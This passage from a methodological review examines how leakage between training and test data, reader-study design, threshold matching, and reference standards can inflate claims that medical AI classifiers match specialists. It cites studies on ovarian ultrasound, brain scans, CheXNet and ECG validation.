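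Three studies from 2026 extend the range. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people to detect leukaemia, and found a gap of 0.04 in AUC. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues used photographs of both eyes of 3,332 patients and found a gap of 1.2 percentage points. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger used joint movements from 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery to tell whether a person was afraid of another injury. The gap there depended heavily on the type of model.

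The table gives both scores for each experiment, with a range where the researchers tried several models. It also includes the autism study, *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, in which 40 children, half of them autistic, each reached for a bottle 40 times.

| Data and task | People | Records per person | Measure | Split by record | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
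| Voice: Parkinson's or healthy | 32 | 6 or 7 | AUC | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Voice at home: severity of Parkinson's | 42 | about 140 | R² | 0.105 | −0.037 |
| Brain slices: Alzheimer's or healthy | 200 | several | accuracy | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Brain slices: early Parkinson's or healthy | 200 | several | accuracy | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Breast tiles: eight tumour types | 82 | 9 to 62 | accuracy | 94% | 60–64% |
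| Breast tiles: malignant or benign | 82 | 9 to 62 | accuracy | 99–100% | 92–95% |
| Heart tiles: heart failure or not | 209 | 11 | accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Tissue tiles: which organ | 83 | up to 700 | accuracy | 99.8–99.9% | 99.7–99.8% |
| Reaching movements: autistic or not | 40 | 40 | accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Hops: high or low fear of injury | 72 | 5 to 10 | accuracy | 70–91% | 63–69% |
| Blood cells: leukaemia or healthy | 73 | about 146 | AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
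| Eye photographs: eight categories | 3,332 | 2 | AUC | 0.925 | 0.913 |

### Why the gap varies

Yagis and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by repeating their brain-scan experiment on ten random subsets of 34 people from the original 200. Accuracy on new people dropped to between 54% and 57%, as expected with less training data. Accuracy with slices split at random was about 99%, at least as high as with all 200 people, so a researcher who used only the random split would not have seen that the smaller sample was a problem. The gap between the two methods grew from about 30 points to more than 40.

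The autism study shows the same pattern. With a random split, the classifier was already perfect with 4 children in the training set. When each child's data was kept together, it performed at chance with 4 and 10 children, and reached 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. But more people don't always close the gap. Yagis and colleagues cite an independent Alzheimer's study with 666 people, in which accuracy was 79% when the researchers split by person and 100% when they split by slice.

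Leakage can raise the score more when the real signal is weaker. The two 200-person brain scan experiments in the table used the same three networks, and the gap between the two splits was 25 to 31 points for Alzheimer's and 44 to 47 for early Parkinson's. The Alzheimer's range includes a second collection of the same size. The gap was larger for Parkinson's mostly because the patient-wise score was lower, since the networks could not detect early Parkinson's at all. On the same breast tiles, the gap was 5 to 7 points when the network classified them as malignant or benign, and about 30 to 34 when it had to choose among eight types.

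The gap between record-wise and patient-wise accuracy can vary between data sets, even for the same disease and network. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reports such variation for a network that classified five-second pieces of EEG recordings from three collections. Splitting by person lowered accuracy by 28.3 points in one collection, 12.8 in another and 4.0 in the third, where the fall was not statistically significant. Readers therefore cannot correct a published record-wise score by subtracting a standard amount.

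Another factor is how much a patient's other records reveal about the correct answer. Slices of one brain look much alike and all carry the same diagnosis, so a network can get the diagnosis right by recognising the brain. Images of a patient's two eyes share a camera, a light source and the patient's pigmentation, but one eye may have a disease that the other doesn't. In the data of Ullah and colleagues, on average 44% of the patients with a given disease had it in only one eye, so a network that recognised the patient and copied the diagnosis from the other eye would often be wrong. Each test eye also has at most one other eye from the same patient in the training data, while a voice recording in the telemonitoring set has well over a hundred other recordings from the same patient.

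The organ task fits this explanation too. Many donors supplied tissue from several organs, so knowing the donor doesn't reveal which organ a tile came from. The task was also so easy that the score on new donors was above 99%, so inflation could add less than one percentage point.

The last factor is model capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern the model can fit. Karbalaie and colleagues ran ten types of model on the same hops. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted measurements, scored 70% with hops split at random and 64% with each person's hops kept together. Extra trees, a large collection of decision trees, scored 91% and 66%. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar hops in the training data, scored 91% and 69%. A random split helps this method because hops from the same person can be in both the training and test data. The paper's text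 says that the simplest models differed by no more than 0.03 between the two splits, but its table shows differences of 0.06 and 0.07.

How the data is split affects the choice of model as well as the score. Extra trees beat logistic regression by 21 points when hops were split at random, but by only two when each person's hops were kept together. A developer who used the random split to choose a model would have greatly overestimated the advantage of extra trees for new patients.

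Neural networks might have the largest gaps, since they have the highest capacity. Albzour also trained neural networks on the cell images, but compared the two splits only for models with frozen features. In these models, a network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simpler classifier learns from those numbers while the network stays unchanged. Albzour expected larger gaps from networks that are trained further on the medical images (fine-tuned networks), because they could memorise how each patient's cells look, but didn't test this.

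*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that, for brain tumour scans, keeping each patient's scans together lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points with frozen features and by 3.3 to 3.6 points with fine-tuned networks. The fine-tuned networks have higher capacity, so higher capacity doesn't always mean a larger gap. The hop experiment is better evidence for the effect of capacity on small sets of measurements than on images.

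Even the 1.2-point gap for eye photographs could change the result of a close comparison with specialists. It matters little if the classifier is far ahead or far behind, but claims of parity often depend on differences of a few points.

### Evidence that the model recognises the patient

A gap between record-wise and patient-wise scores doesn't show which is right or why they differ. Little argued that the patient-wise score might be too low because the model had underfitted. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, compared both scores with accuracy on new people. They took two phone recordings from each participant, set a third of the participants aside, and ran both kinds of cross-validation on the rest. For one type of classifier, record-wise cross-validation gave an accuracy of about 74% and patient-wise about 63%. When the classifier was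 tested on the participants set aside, the record-wise estimate proved about 20 points too high and the patient-wise estimate about 10. For a random forest, the record-wise estimate was off by more than 25 points and the patient-wise estimate by about 3. Patient-wise cross-validation therefore overestimated accuracy here, though by much less than record-wise, whereas Little's objection would predict an underestimate.

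Ullah and colleagues isolated the effect of having data from the same patient in both training and testing. For 362 of the 500 test patients, they moved the left eye into the training data and tested on the right eye. The other 138 patients had neither eye in training. They removed an equal number of other eyes to keep the training set the same size, then compared this network with one trained without any of the 500 patients.

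On the 362 right eyes, the exposed network had an AUC of 0.925 and the other network 0.913. On the eyes of the 138 unseen patients, the exposed network had no advantage (0.911 against 0.915). The gain appeared only where the network had seen the patient's other eye. The gain was between 1.0 and 1.4 points in each of three repeats, but the group tested only one repeat statistically, and the gain in that repeat could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17).

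Shuffling the diagnoses gives stronger evidence, because it breaks the link between the labels and the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a test that gives all of a patient's records the same shuffled label, so a record-wise AUC above 0.5 measures how well the classifier recognises people. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each data set. The share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as the one from the true diagnoses is a p-value for whether the classifier has also learned anything about the disease.

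Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to the same 32-person voice collection that the 2026 audit used, and the shuffled AUCs were well above 0.5. The same was true in every other data set they tried, including one with 240 people and one with 290. The test requires each patient to have a single diagnosis that applies to all their records, so in this form it doesn't work for patients whose two eyes have different diseases or whose symptoms change over time.

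Yagis and colleagues ran a simpler version by giving each of their 200 people a random label. The networks predicted the label for 94% to 96% of the slices when slices from the same person were in both the training and test sets, and for about 50% when they weren't. Because the labels were random, this shows that an accuracy of 95% can come entirely from recognising people.

In the autism study, a classifier trained to identify which child made each movement was right 100% of the time. A classifier trained on diagnoses might not rely on recognising children, so *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* also reports a test with shuffled diagnoses. When movements were split at random, every shuffled run scored above 50%, and the perfect score with the true diagnoses was not significantly better (p = 0.17). When each child's movements were kept together,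 the shuffled runs centred on 50% and the true diagnoses gave 75%, a significant difference. Only the second result is evidence that autistic and other children move differently.

Another experiment in that study shows that leakage can make the classifier itself worse as well as distort its score. The researchers tested on children the classifier had never seen, and chose its settings by cross-validation on the remaining children. Accuracy on new children was 75% when this inner cross-validation kept each child's movements together, but only 58%, not significantly better than chance, when it split movements at random. The random split had favoured settings that helped the classifier recognise individual children but were poor for diagnosis.

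### Leakage that grouping does not stop

Leakage can also occur without repeated records. The third data set of Datta and Miranda Soberanis has one blood sample from each of 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's, so any split of the samples is also a split by patient. Each sample has 22,277 measurements of gene activity, called probes. That is too many for 59 people, so researchers usually choose a small set of probes first.

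The audit compared two ways of choosing the 50 probes that differ most between ill and healthy people. The AUC was 0.998 when the probes were chosen using all 59 people before cross-validation, and 0.711 when they were chosen again in each round using only the people in the training set. The samples, folds and model were the same in both cases.

The inflation comes from chance differences. If no gene were linked to Parkinson's, about 1,100 of the 22,277 probes would still differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. Choosing the most different probes using all 59 people favours those that happen to separate these people, including the ones later used as test cases. The test cases then show the same pattern because their data were used to select it. The same thing happens in the constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, which has 60 cases with random diagnoses.

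The effect of selecting probes on everybody, rather than on the training people only, depends on whether the selection uses the diagnoses. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis chose the 50 probes that varied most from person to person, without looking at who was ill, the AUC was about 0.5 either way. Using the diagnoses is valid within the training data, where it raised the same model's AUC from about 0.5 to 0.71, and to 0.80 with 1,000 probes.

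The hop study may have this problem even in its patient-wise scores. Karbalaie and colleagues ranked movement features once on pooled data, using the fear labels, and kept the same ten features for every test. If people in the pooled data later served as test cases, their labels had already influenced the choice of features, although the researchers argue that their method kept information from the test folds out of the feature set. Comparing the splits is still informative because both used the same ten features, but the scores of 63% to 69% for new people could be too high.

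Patient-wise splits also leave confounds in place, and the blood samples contain one that was not in the published records. Datta and Miranda Soberanis worked out from codes in the file names that the samples had come in two groups, one with 18 patients and 18 healthy people and the other with 22 patients and one healthy person. The two groups could be distinguished by gene activity even among patients only, with an AUC of 0.906, so they differed in some aspect of recruitment or laboratory handling. A classifier could use that difference to predict who was ill. In the balanced group of 36, where this doesn't work, the AUC for the diagnosis was still 0.838, though with so few people the confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.

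Grouping also fails when nobody knows which records belong together. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images in a popular public collection of brain tumour scans had a copy in the training set, usually mirrored or rotated. The collection came already divided into training and test images, and its description said that it was free of leakage. Its compilers had imported 1,755 slices between two and five times. Of the 917 test images from one source, 915 came from patients who also had images in the training set. Anyone who used the supplied division would therefore have had a leaky test.

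Finally, researchers can keep each patient's images together and still choose a split that makes accuracy look higher. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, trained four networks on brain scans from 40 people, half of them with early signs of Parkinson's. When images were split at random, accuracy was about 99% or higher. When each person's images were kept together, the test set had only four people, and the best network scored 67%. Rahman then redrew the four test people several times and reported the most favourable draw, in which the same network scored 81%. Rahman labels this result a best case. Without that label, readers could not tell that the 81% depended on which four people were in the test set.

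### The CheXNet split

Patient overlap became an issue in one of the best-known claims that an AI matches specialists. In November 2017, a Stanford group announced that CheXNet, its neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, performed at the level of radiologists. The data came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. The first version of the paper described a random split of the whole collection, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, and did not mention keeping each patient's X-rays together. With a split like that, many patients would have X-rays in both sets.

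A later version of the paper reported 28,744 patients in the training set, 1,672 in the validation set and 389 in the test set, which had 420 images. It also stated that no patient appeared in more than one set. Without these details, readers could not have known whether the model compared with the radiologists had been tested on new patients. Neither version compares the two splits on the same data, so the size of any inflation in the first results is unknown.

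## Reader studies: classifier and specialists on the same cases

In a reader study, clinicians (the readers) and a classifier judge the same cases, and researchers score both against the same reference standard. Using the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult set of patients tends to lower both scores. But even if every test patient is new to the classifier, the result depends on the choice of threshold, how the researchers average the readers' scores and calculate the uncertainty, and what the readers were allowed to see.

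### The ovarian ultrasound study

Doctors use ultrasound to judge whether an ovarian tumour is benign or malignant, because a biopsy could spread a cancer. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) compared neural networks with 33 expert and 33 non-expert examiners on 2,660 patients, of whom 1,085 had cancer. The experts had a median of 17 years' experience in gynaecological ultrasound and the non-experts 5.

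The examiners gave 51,179 verdicts, and at least seven experts and six non-experts judged each patient. No examiner judged patients from their own hospital. The team trained a separate network for each of 19 hospitals, using data from the others, so each network was also tested on patients from a hospital outside its training data. The network scored each of a patient's images, usually about four, and an average score above 0.5 counted as malignant. The reference standard was laboratory examination of the tumour after surgery. Five of the researchers have applied for a patent on the method, and three hold stock in the company involved.

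At a threshold of 0.5, the networks had a sensitivity of 84.88% and a specificity of 87.30%. The experts averaged 82.40% sensitivity and 82.67% specificity, and the non-experts 78.71% and 77.27%. When the team held the networks' specificity at the experts' level of 82.67%, the networks detected 89.31% of the cancers, 6.9 percentage points more than the experts (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 9.3). The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

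| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, on average | 82.40% | 82.67% | about 191 | about 273 |
| Networks at the 0.5 threshold | 84.88% | 87.30% | about 164 | about 200 |
| Networks at the experts' specificity | 89.31% | 82.67% | about 116 | about 273 |
| Networks at the experts' sensitivity | 82.40% | 88.83% | about 191 | about 176 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the networks miss 27 fewer cancers than the experts and raise 73 fewer false alarms, but there is no obvious way to combine these differences into a single measure. When specificity is matched, both raise the same number of false alarms and the networks find about 75 more cancers. A difference in how readily each labels a case as cancer can't explain that result.

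Matching matters even more when the networks are compared with one expert at a time. Christiansen and colleagues published every examiner's results alongside the networks' on the same patients. At the 0.5 threshold, the networks did better than 13 of the 33 experts on both measures. Each of the other 20 experts did better than the networks on one measure and worse on the other, so neither is clearly better in those comparisons.

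To rank them anyway, the team used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. The networks had a higher F1 (85.16%) than all 66 examiners, although the best expert reached 85.04%. But F1 depends on prevalence, because positive predictive value does. If 10% of the patients had cancer instead of 41%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, seven of the experts would have a higher F1 than the networks at the 0.5 threshold. All seven had higher specificity than the networks, and specificity affects F1 more when fewer patients have cancer.

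Matched thresholds also have a drawback, as the results from Monza in Italy show. The experts detected 83% of the 59 cancers there with a specificity of 91%, while the network detected 71% with a specificity of 94%. The network's AUC in Monza was 0.96, higher than the 0.93 for all hospitals together, so it ranked Monza's patients well, but the threshold of 0.5 was too high for them.

Researchers need the correct diagnoses to match thresholds, so the matched comparison measures only how well the networks separate malignant from benign tumours. The result at the preset threshold is closer to what Monza would have got.

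### The averaging error

Matching the networks to the experts' average is also a problem because the average understates how good the experts are. Suppose one reader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another has 60% and 95%. Their average is 77.5% on both measures, so a classifier with 80% on both appears to beat them.

The two readers may be equally skilled and differ only in how readily they call a case positive. A standard way to model this is the binormal curve. It assumes that a reader's suspicion varies among ill patients and among healthy patients according to two bell curves, here of equal width. Every point on one reader's curve then satisfies:

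z(sensitivity) + z(specificity) = d

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies, and d measures how well the reader separates the two groups. For both readers, d is 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.898. At a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are equal, each z is half of d, or 0.949, which corresponds to 83%. Readers with this skill could therefore reach 83% on both measures, and the classifier's 80% lies below their curve.

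The classifier's d is 1.68. At a specificity of 60%, its sensitivity would be 92%, against 95% for the first reader. At a specificity of 95%, its sensitivity would be 52%, against 60% for the second reader. The classifier is therefore less sensitive than each reader at that reader's specificity, although it performs better than their average.

This happens because an ROC curve bows above the straight line between any two of its points, so the average of those points falls below the curve. *Human Versus Machine* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which some human beats the model at every threshold but the model still beats the average human. Researchers who combine many studies of one diagnostic test have the same problem because the studies use different thresholds. They fit a summary ROC curve to the results instead of averaging them, and this method also works for readers.

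The ovarian experts differed almost as much as the two imaginary readers. One had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 94%, and another had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 63%. Averaging d over all 33 experts gives a curve with a sensitivity of about 84% at the matched specificity, instead of 82.4%. The averaging error therefore accounts for less than two points of the networks' 6.9-point lead, leaving a lead of about five points.

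*Human Versus Machine* objects to drawing ROC curves for humans because doctors work in the narrow range of thresholds that suits their practice. This leaves little data for the rest of the curve, so fitting one requires assumptions about its shape. The paper considers matched thresholds the best of the common methods, but objects that researchers choose which one or two points to match. It recommends finding out which reader or model does the least harm at each combination of prevalence and costs.

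With the two imaginary readers, the classifier and 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the calculation looks like this.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Least harmful if one missed case is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with 95% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 5 | 360 | more than 12 false alarms |
| Classifier with 80% on both | 20 | 180 | 6.75 to 12 false alarms |
| Reader with 60% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 40 | 45 | fewer than 6.75 false alarms |

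So the classifier is the best choice of the three for a middle range of relative weights on missed cases and false alarms, even though it separates ill from healthy less well than either reader. A reader who moved to the middle of the curve would miss 17 cases and raise 154 false alarms, fewer of each than the classifier. A claim of parity is about whether the classifier is as skilled as the readers, which is a separate question from whether it is worth using.

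### Variation between readers and between patients

Another group of specialists would have scored differently on the same patients, and the same specialists would have scored differently on other patients. Multi-reader multi-case analysis takes both into account. In simplified form, if every reader judges every case, the uncertainty of the readers' average is:

variance = V_readers / R + V_cases / C + V_rest / (R × C)

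R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. V_readers measures how much readers differ from each other, V_cases measures how much cases differ in difficulty, and V_rest covers all other variation, such as one reader having trouble with one kind of case. Adding patients shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

The sensitivities of the 33 ovarian experts have a standard deviation of about 6 points, part of which is chance. Differences between the 33 readers contribute a standard error of 6/√33, or about 1 point, to their average sensitivity. With two readers, it would be 6/√2, or about 4.2 points, giving a margin of error of at least 8 points however many patients they judge. A study with two radiologists can therefore measure those two precisely but provides little information about radiologists in general.

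Junior doctors can differ even more. In *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists with one to five years' experience judged 463 lung nodules, 241 of them malignant. The radiologists' sensitivities ranged from 40% to 95% and their specificities from 42% to 93%. The radiologist with the lowest sensitivity also had the highest specificity, so some of this spread comes from different thresholds for calling a nodule malignant.

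Zhu and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 69.3% for 12 junior radiologists (95% confidence interval 67.6% to 70.9%). That interval is very narrow for 12 people who differed by up to 55 points. Its width is what we would expect from 12 × 241 = 2,892 independent readings, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about how other junior radiologists would do. The main comparison holds despite this error because the DeepFAN network detected 95.0% of the malignant nodules, but doing better than junior radiologists isn't evidence that it matches specialists.

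The ovarian study contains a similar overstatement. The networks had a higher F1 than each of the 33 experts, and the statistical test gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, which is exactly the chance that 33 fair coins all land on the same side. The test assumes that the 33 comparisons are independent, but the experts judged overlapping sets of patients and were compared with the same networks, so patients who happened to suit the networks would have shifted many of the comparisons in the same direction. The confidence interval of 4.7 to 9.3 points is a better guide to how certain the lead is.

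Readers are also rarely a random sample of their profession. Christiansen and colleagues recruited examiners at the participating hospitals, and 30 of the 33 experts worked at referral centres for gynaecological cancer. The researchers think their experts were better than average, in which case the networks' lead over average experts would be larger than the study found.

### Many images from each patient

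Keeping each patient's images together prevents leakage, but it doesn't make those images independent. Suppose a study tests a classifier on 200 ill patients with 10 images each, and it detects the disease in 90% of the 2,000 images. Treating the images as independent gives a margin of error of 1.3 points. If verdicts on images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size gives:

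2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = about 364

The margin of error is then 3.1 points. A classifier that scored two points above a fixed benchmark of 88% would look significantly better with the first margin but not the second.

One remedy is to resample whole patients. The researchers draw 200 patients at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep all the images of each one. They recalculate the sensitivity, repeat the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Another remedy is to combine each patient's images into one verdict, as the ovarian study did.

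Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections*, took neither step in their main analysis. They trained a network to find spinal infections on CT scans, which are X-ray images of thin slices of the body. They tested it on 37 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and 30 from another hospital, and scored each slice separately.

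In the group of 37, the network detected 96.2% of the infected slices, while two radiologists detected 45.5% and 18.2%. In the group of 30, the network detected 98.2% and the radiologists 38.8% and 32.8%. The study's 157 patients, including those used for training, had an average of 119 slices each, about 14 of which showed infection.

At that rate, the 37 patients would have about 500 infected slices. If slices from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 would provide only as much information as about 69 independent ones, and the margin of error for the network's sensitivity would grow from 1.7 points to 4.5. The confidence intervals and tests that Yu and colleagues describe don't account for this correlation. Clustering alone can't explain a 50-point lead, but other figures in the paper make that lead hard to interpret.

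For the 37 patients, the paper reports that the network had an accuracy of 89.4%, a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 90.5%. These figures cannot all be correct, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The paper also reports two different values for the first radiologist's specificity without AI help, 89.6% in one table and 95.2% in another.

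The confidence intervals are also odd. If both had been scored on the same slices, the first radiologist's interval for sensitivity should be about two and a half times as wide as the network's. The published interval runs from 23% to 71%, more than ten times as wide as the network's. This suggests that the radiologists were scored on far fewer slices than the network.

The study also shows how strongly errors can cluster. Yu and colleagues ran the network on 127 people without a spinal infection and counted a person as positive if any slice was positive. There was only one false alarm, giving a specificity of 99.2%. Yet among the 37 infected patients, the network had wrongly flagged 9.5% of the uninfected slices. If errors fell on slices at random at that rate, an uninfected person with 119 slices would almost certainly get a false alarm. The errors must therefore have been concentrated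 in infected patients, perhaps on slices next to the infection.

### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

At the patient level, the network found all 37 infections. Yu and colleagues called its performance equivalent to that of both radiologists because the differences had p-values above 0.05. Such p-values mean the data are consistent with no real difference, but with few patients they could also be consistent with a large difference.

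McNemar's test, the usual test for comparing two sets of verdicts on the same patients, uses only the patients on whom the two disagree. If a network missed five of 37 infections (14%) and a radiologist found them all, the exact version of the test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, so the difference would not be significant. If researchers treat a non-significant difference as equivalence, they can claim equivalence more easily with a smaller study.

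A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence instead. Before the study, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept. They may claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (classifier minus specialists) lies above the negative of that margin. The table applies a margin of five percentage points in sensitivity to three invented results and to the matched result from the ovarian study.

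| Difference in sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point (−9 to +7) | no | no |
| −2 points (−3.5 to −0.5) | yes, classifier worse | yes |
| +1 point (−3 to +5) | no | yes |
| +6.9 points (+4.7 to +9.3), ovarian study | yes, classifier better | yes |

In the top row, there is no significant difference, but the classifier could be nine points worse. In the next row, the classifier is significantly worse than the specialists, but by less than the margin. Researchers have to justify the margin medically, because it determines whether such a classifier is good enough. With a margin of five points, a classifier can miss up to 50 more cases per 1,000 ill patients than the specialists do and still count as non-inferior. If researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make almost any classifier count as non-inferior.

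Narrow margins need many patients. Suppose a classifier and a specialist both have a sensitivity of 85% and disagree on 15% of the ill patients. For an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority with a five-point margin, a study needs about this many ill patients:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² = about 470

This covers only the variation between patients. If the claim is about specialists in general, the study also needs enough readers.

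According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, Ioannis Sechopoulos and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Centre tested a commercial AI system on 2,652 mammograms, 653 of which showed breast cancer. They compared its results with 28,296 readings that 101 radiologists had made in nine earlier studies. The system's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' was 0.814, and the system met the test for non-inferiority.

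The system had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101 radiologists, but the best radiologists outperformed it in all nine data sets. A system can therefore be non-inferior to the average of many readers without matching the best of them. AUC also covers every threshold, including ones that no screening programme would use. The system had higher sensitivity than 55 of the 101 radiologists.

### The choice of reference standard

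Every score in a reader study measures agreement with the reference standard, so errors in the standard can change which reader scores higher. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. A classifier that copies the panel perfectly scores 100%, although it is right on only 90% of the images. A specialist who is right on 95%, and whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, agrees with the panel on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, and so scores 14 points below the classifier despite being more accurate.

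This can happen when the same doctors, or colleagues with the same habits, label both the training data and the test data. The bias favors the readers instead if they sit on the panel, as in the eye study by Gulshan and colleagues.

In the spinal study, laboratory tests confirmed that each patient had an infection, but doctors judged which slices showed it. A technician outlined the infected areas under the supervision of two radiologists, who did not see the laboratory results. The network learned from outlines made this way. The two radiologists compared with the network had no part in the outlining, so their scores could fall if they placed the edge of an infection differently. With about 14 infected slices per patient, marking one slice fewer at each end lowers sensitivity by roughly 14 percentage points, even if the radiologist finds every infection.

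That can't account for a sensitivity of 18%, but the patient-level result suggests that slices were the wrong unit for judging the radiologists. The radiologist who marked 18% of the infected slices did not differ significantly from the network in identifying infected patients. One marked slice is enough to send a patient for further tests, so a doctor has little reason to mark the rest.

The ovarian study uses tissue from surgery instead of a panel, so the comparison includes only patients who had surgery, all within 120 days of the ultrasound. Doctors often leave a tumour that looks harmless in place and check it again later, so the benign tumours in the test were ones that somebody had a reason to remove.

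Christiansen and colleagues also ran the network on 233 patients in Stockholm whose doctors had monitored the tumour without operating. Its specificity was 92.7%, compared with 76.0% on the benign tumours among Stockholm's surgical patients in the main test. The network, hospital and threshold were the same, so most or all of the difference came from the type of patient. The experts' specificity might also have been higher on these 233 patients, but no examiner judged them.

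The share of test patients with cancer was also unusually high, at 41%. The team had asked each hospital for at least 50 consecutive cancers and at least 50 benign tumours examined just before or after them. At 41% prevalence, 82% of the networks' positive results were correct. If 10% of patients had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, 43% of the networks' positive results would be correct, and 35% of the experts'.

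### Information withheld from the readers

The ovarian examiners judged stored images without clinical information, whereas a doctor in a clinic can move the ultrasound probe to see a doubtful area from another angle and knows the patient's age, symptoms and blood test results. Christiansen and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may have made the examiners perform worse than they would in practice, but note that a network could use clinical data too.

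The handicap probably matters most in difficult cases, which is where the networks gained their lead. The examiners rated each verdict as certain, probable or uncertain, and Christiansen and colleagues published separate results for each rating.

| Expert's confidence | Verdicts | Experts' sensitivity and specificity | Networks' sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 16,209 | 90.6% and 90.4% | 90.3% and 91.4% |
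| Probable | 9,516 | 74.2% and 73.4% | 79.2% and 82.3% |
| Uncertain | 1,619 | 61.5% and 62.4% | 76.1% and 78.0% |

The networks and the experts did about equally well when the experts were certain, which was 59% of the time, but the networks were clearly better when the experts were unsure. In practice, an unsure doctor can scan again, order an MRI scan or ask a colleague, but the experts in the study had to decide from the images alone. The study shows that the networks do better than experts when both have only a few stored images. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain if the experts could use everything they normally have.

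The same limit applies to the team's simulation of how hospitals refer patients. The experts in the simulation saw the same stored images as the non-experts, while a real referral usually means a new examination by a more skilled person. Under current practice, a non-expert sends patients to an expert if the tumour looks malignant or the diagnosis is uncertain. Since two people then have to pick up most cancers, sensitivity was only 73.8%, with a specificity of 87.9%. In the alternative, a non-expert and the network each classified the tumour, and an expert decided when the two results differed. Sensitivity rose to 85.8%, specificity fell to 85.1%, and referrals to experts dropped by 63%.

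In most of the mammography cases, the AI system had less information than the radiologists, who also had material such as the woman's earlier mammograms. Sechopoulos and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why the best radiologists outperformed it. A small change can be easier to see next to an older image, so the comparison may have underestimated the system's ability to read a single mammogram. It was still a realistic comparison with radiologists who have earlier images available.

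Christiansen and colleagues had planned to compare the networks' verdicts with those of the doctors who examined the patients in person, but most of the hospitals had not recorded the doctors' verdicts systematically. The trial registry entry *Can ovarian cancer detection be improved using AI-driven diagnostic support* (ISRCTN, 2023) describes a later study that makes this comparison. It was designed for more than 700 patients, with at least 300 assessments by experts and 400 by non-experts, who record their verdicts without seeing the network's. It also includes patients who are monitored for at least nine months instead of having surgery. The registry lists the study as completed but shows no results.

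## Tests in new hospitals, on realistic cases and in use

A patient-wise test uses patients the classifier hasn't seen, but they usually come from the same hospital as the training patients. The same scanners produced the training and test images, the same staff labelled them, and the patients in both sets entered the study by the same route. If a hospital X-rays its emergency patients on one machine and its outpatients on another, and pneumonia is more common among the emergency patients, a classifier can raise its score by recognising the machine. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set doesn't prevent this, because the link between machine and disease also holds for the hospital's new patients. The classifier would lose this advantage in a hospital with only one machine.

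Training and test patients also share a case mix, meaning the range and severity of their diseases. A classifier developed at a cancer centre may have been trained on few of the harmless lesions that are common in general practice. External validation tests the classifier on patients from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data, so both the equipment and the case mix change. The result still depends on which hospital the researchers choose and how its patients entered the study.

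### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers with data from several hospitals can treat each in turn as the new one. In leave-one-centre-out cross-validation, each fold contains all the patients from one hospital, so a classifier is never trained on data from the hospital where it is tested. The ovarian ultrasound networks were tested this way.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this method predicts performance in a new hospital better than a random split does. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The team combined 103,438 recordings from five sources, three Chinese, one American and one mostly German. They trained four types of model to recognise 16 abnormal findings and normal heart rhythm.

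The researchers first tested the common situation in which a developer has data from only one source. For each source, they ran five-fold cross-validation, trained a model on all of the source's data, and applied the model to the other four sources. Five sources, four models and two ways of averaging the AUC over the diagnoses gave 40 comparisons. In 39 of them, the cross-validated AUC was higher than the average AUC in the other sources. The largest gap was 0.24.

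Their second experiment compared two estimates based on several sources.

1. Set one source aside to play the part of the new hospital.
2. Mix the other four sources, divide the recordings at random into four folds and cross-validate. This gives the ordinary estimate.
3. Cross-validate the same four sources again with one source in each fold. This gives the source-wise estimate.
4. Train a final model on all four and measure its AUC in the source set aside.
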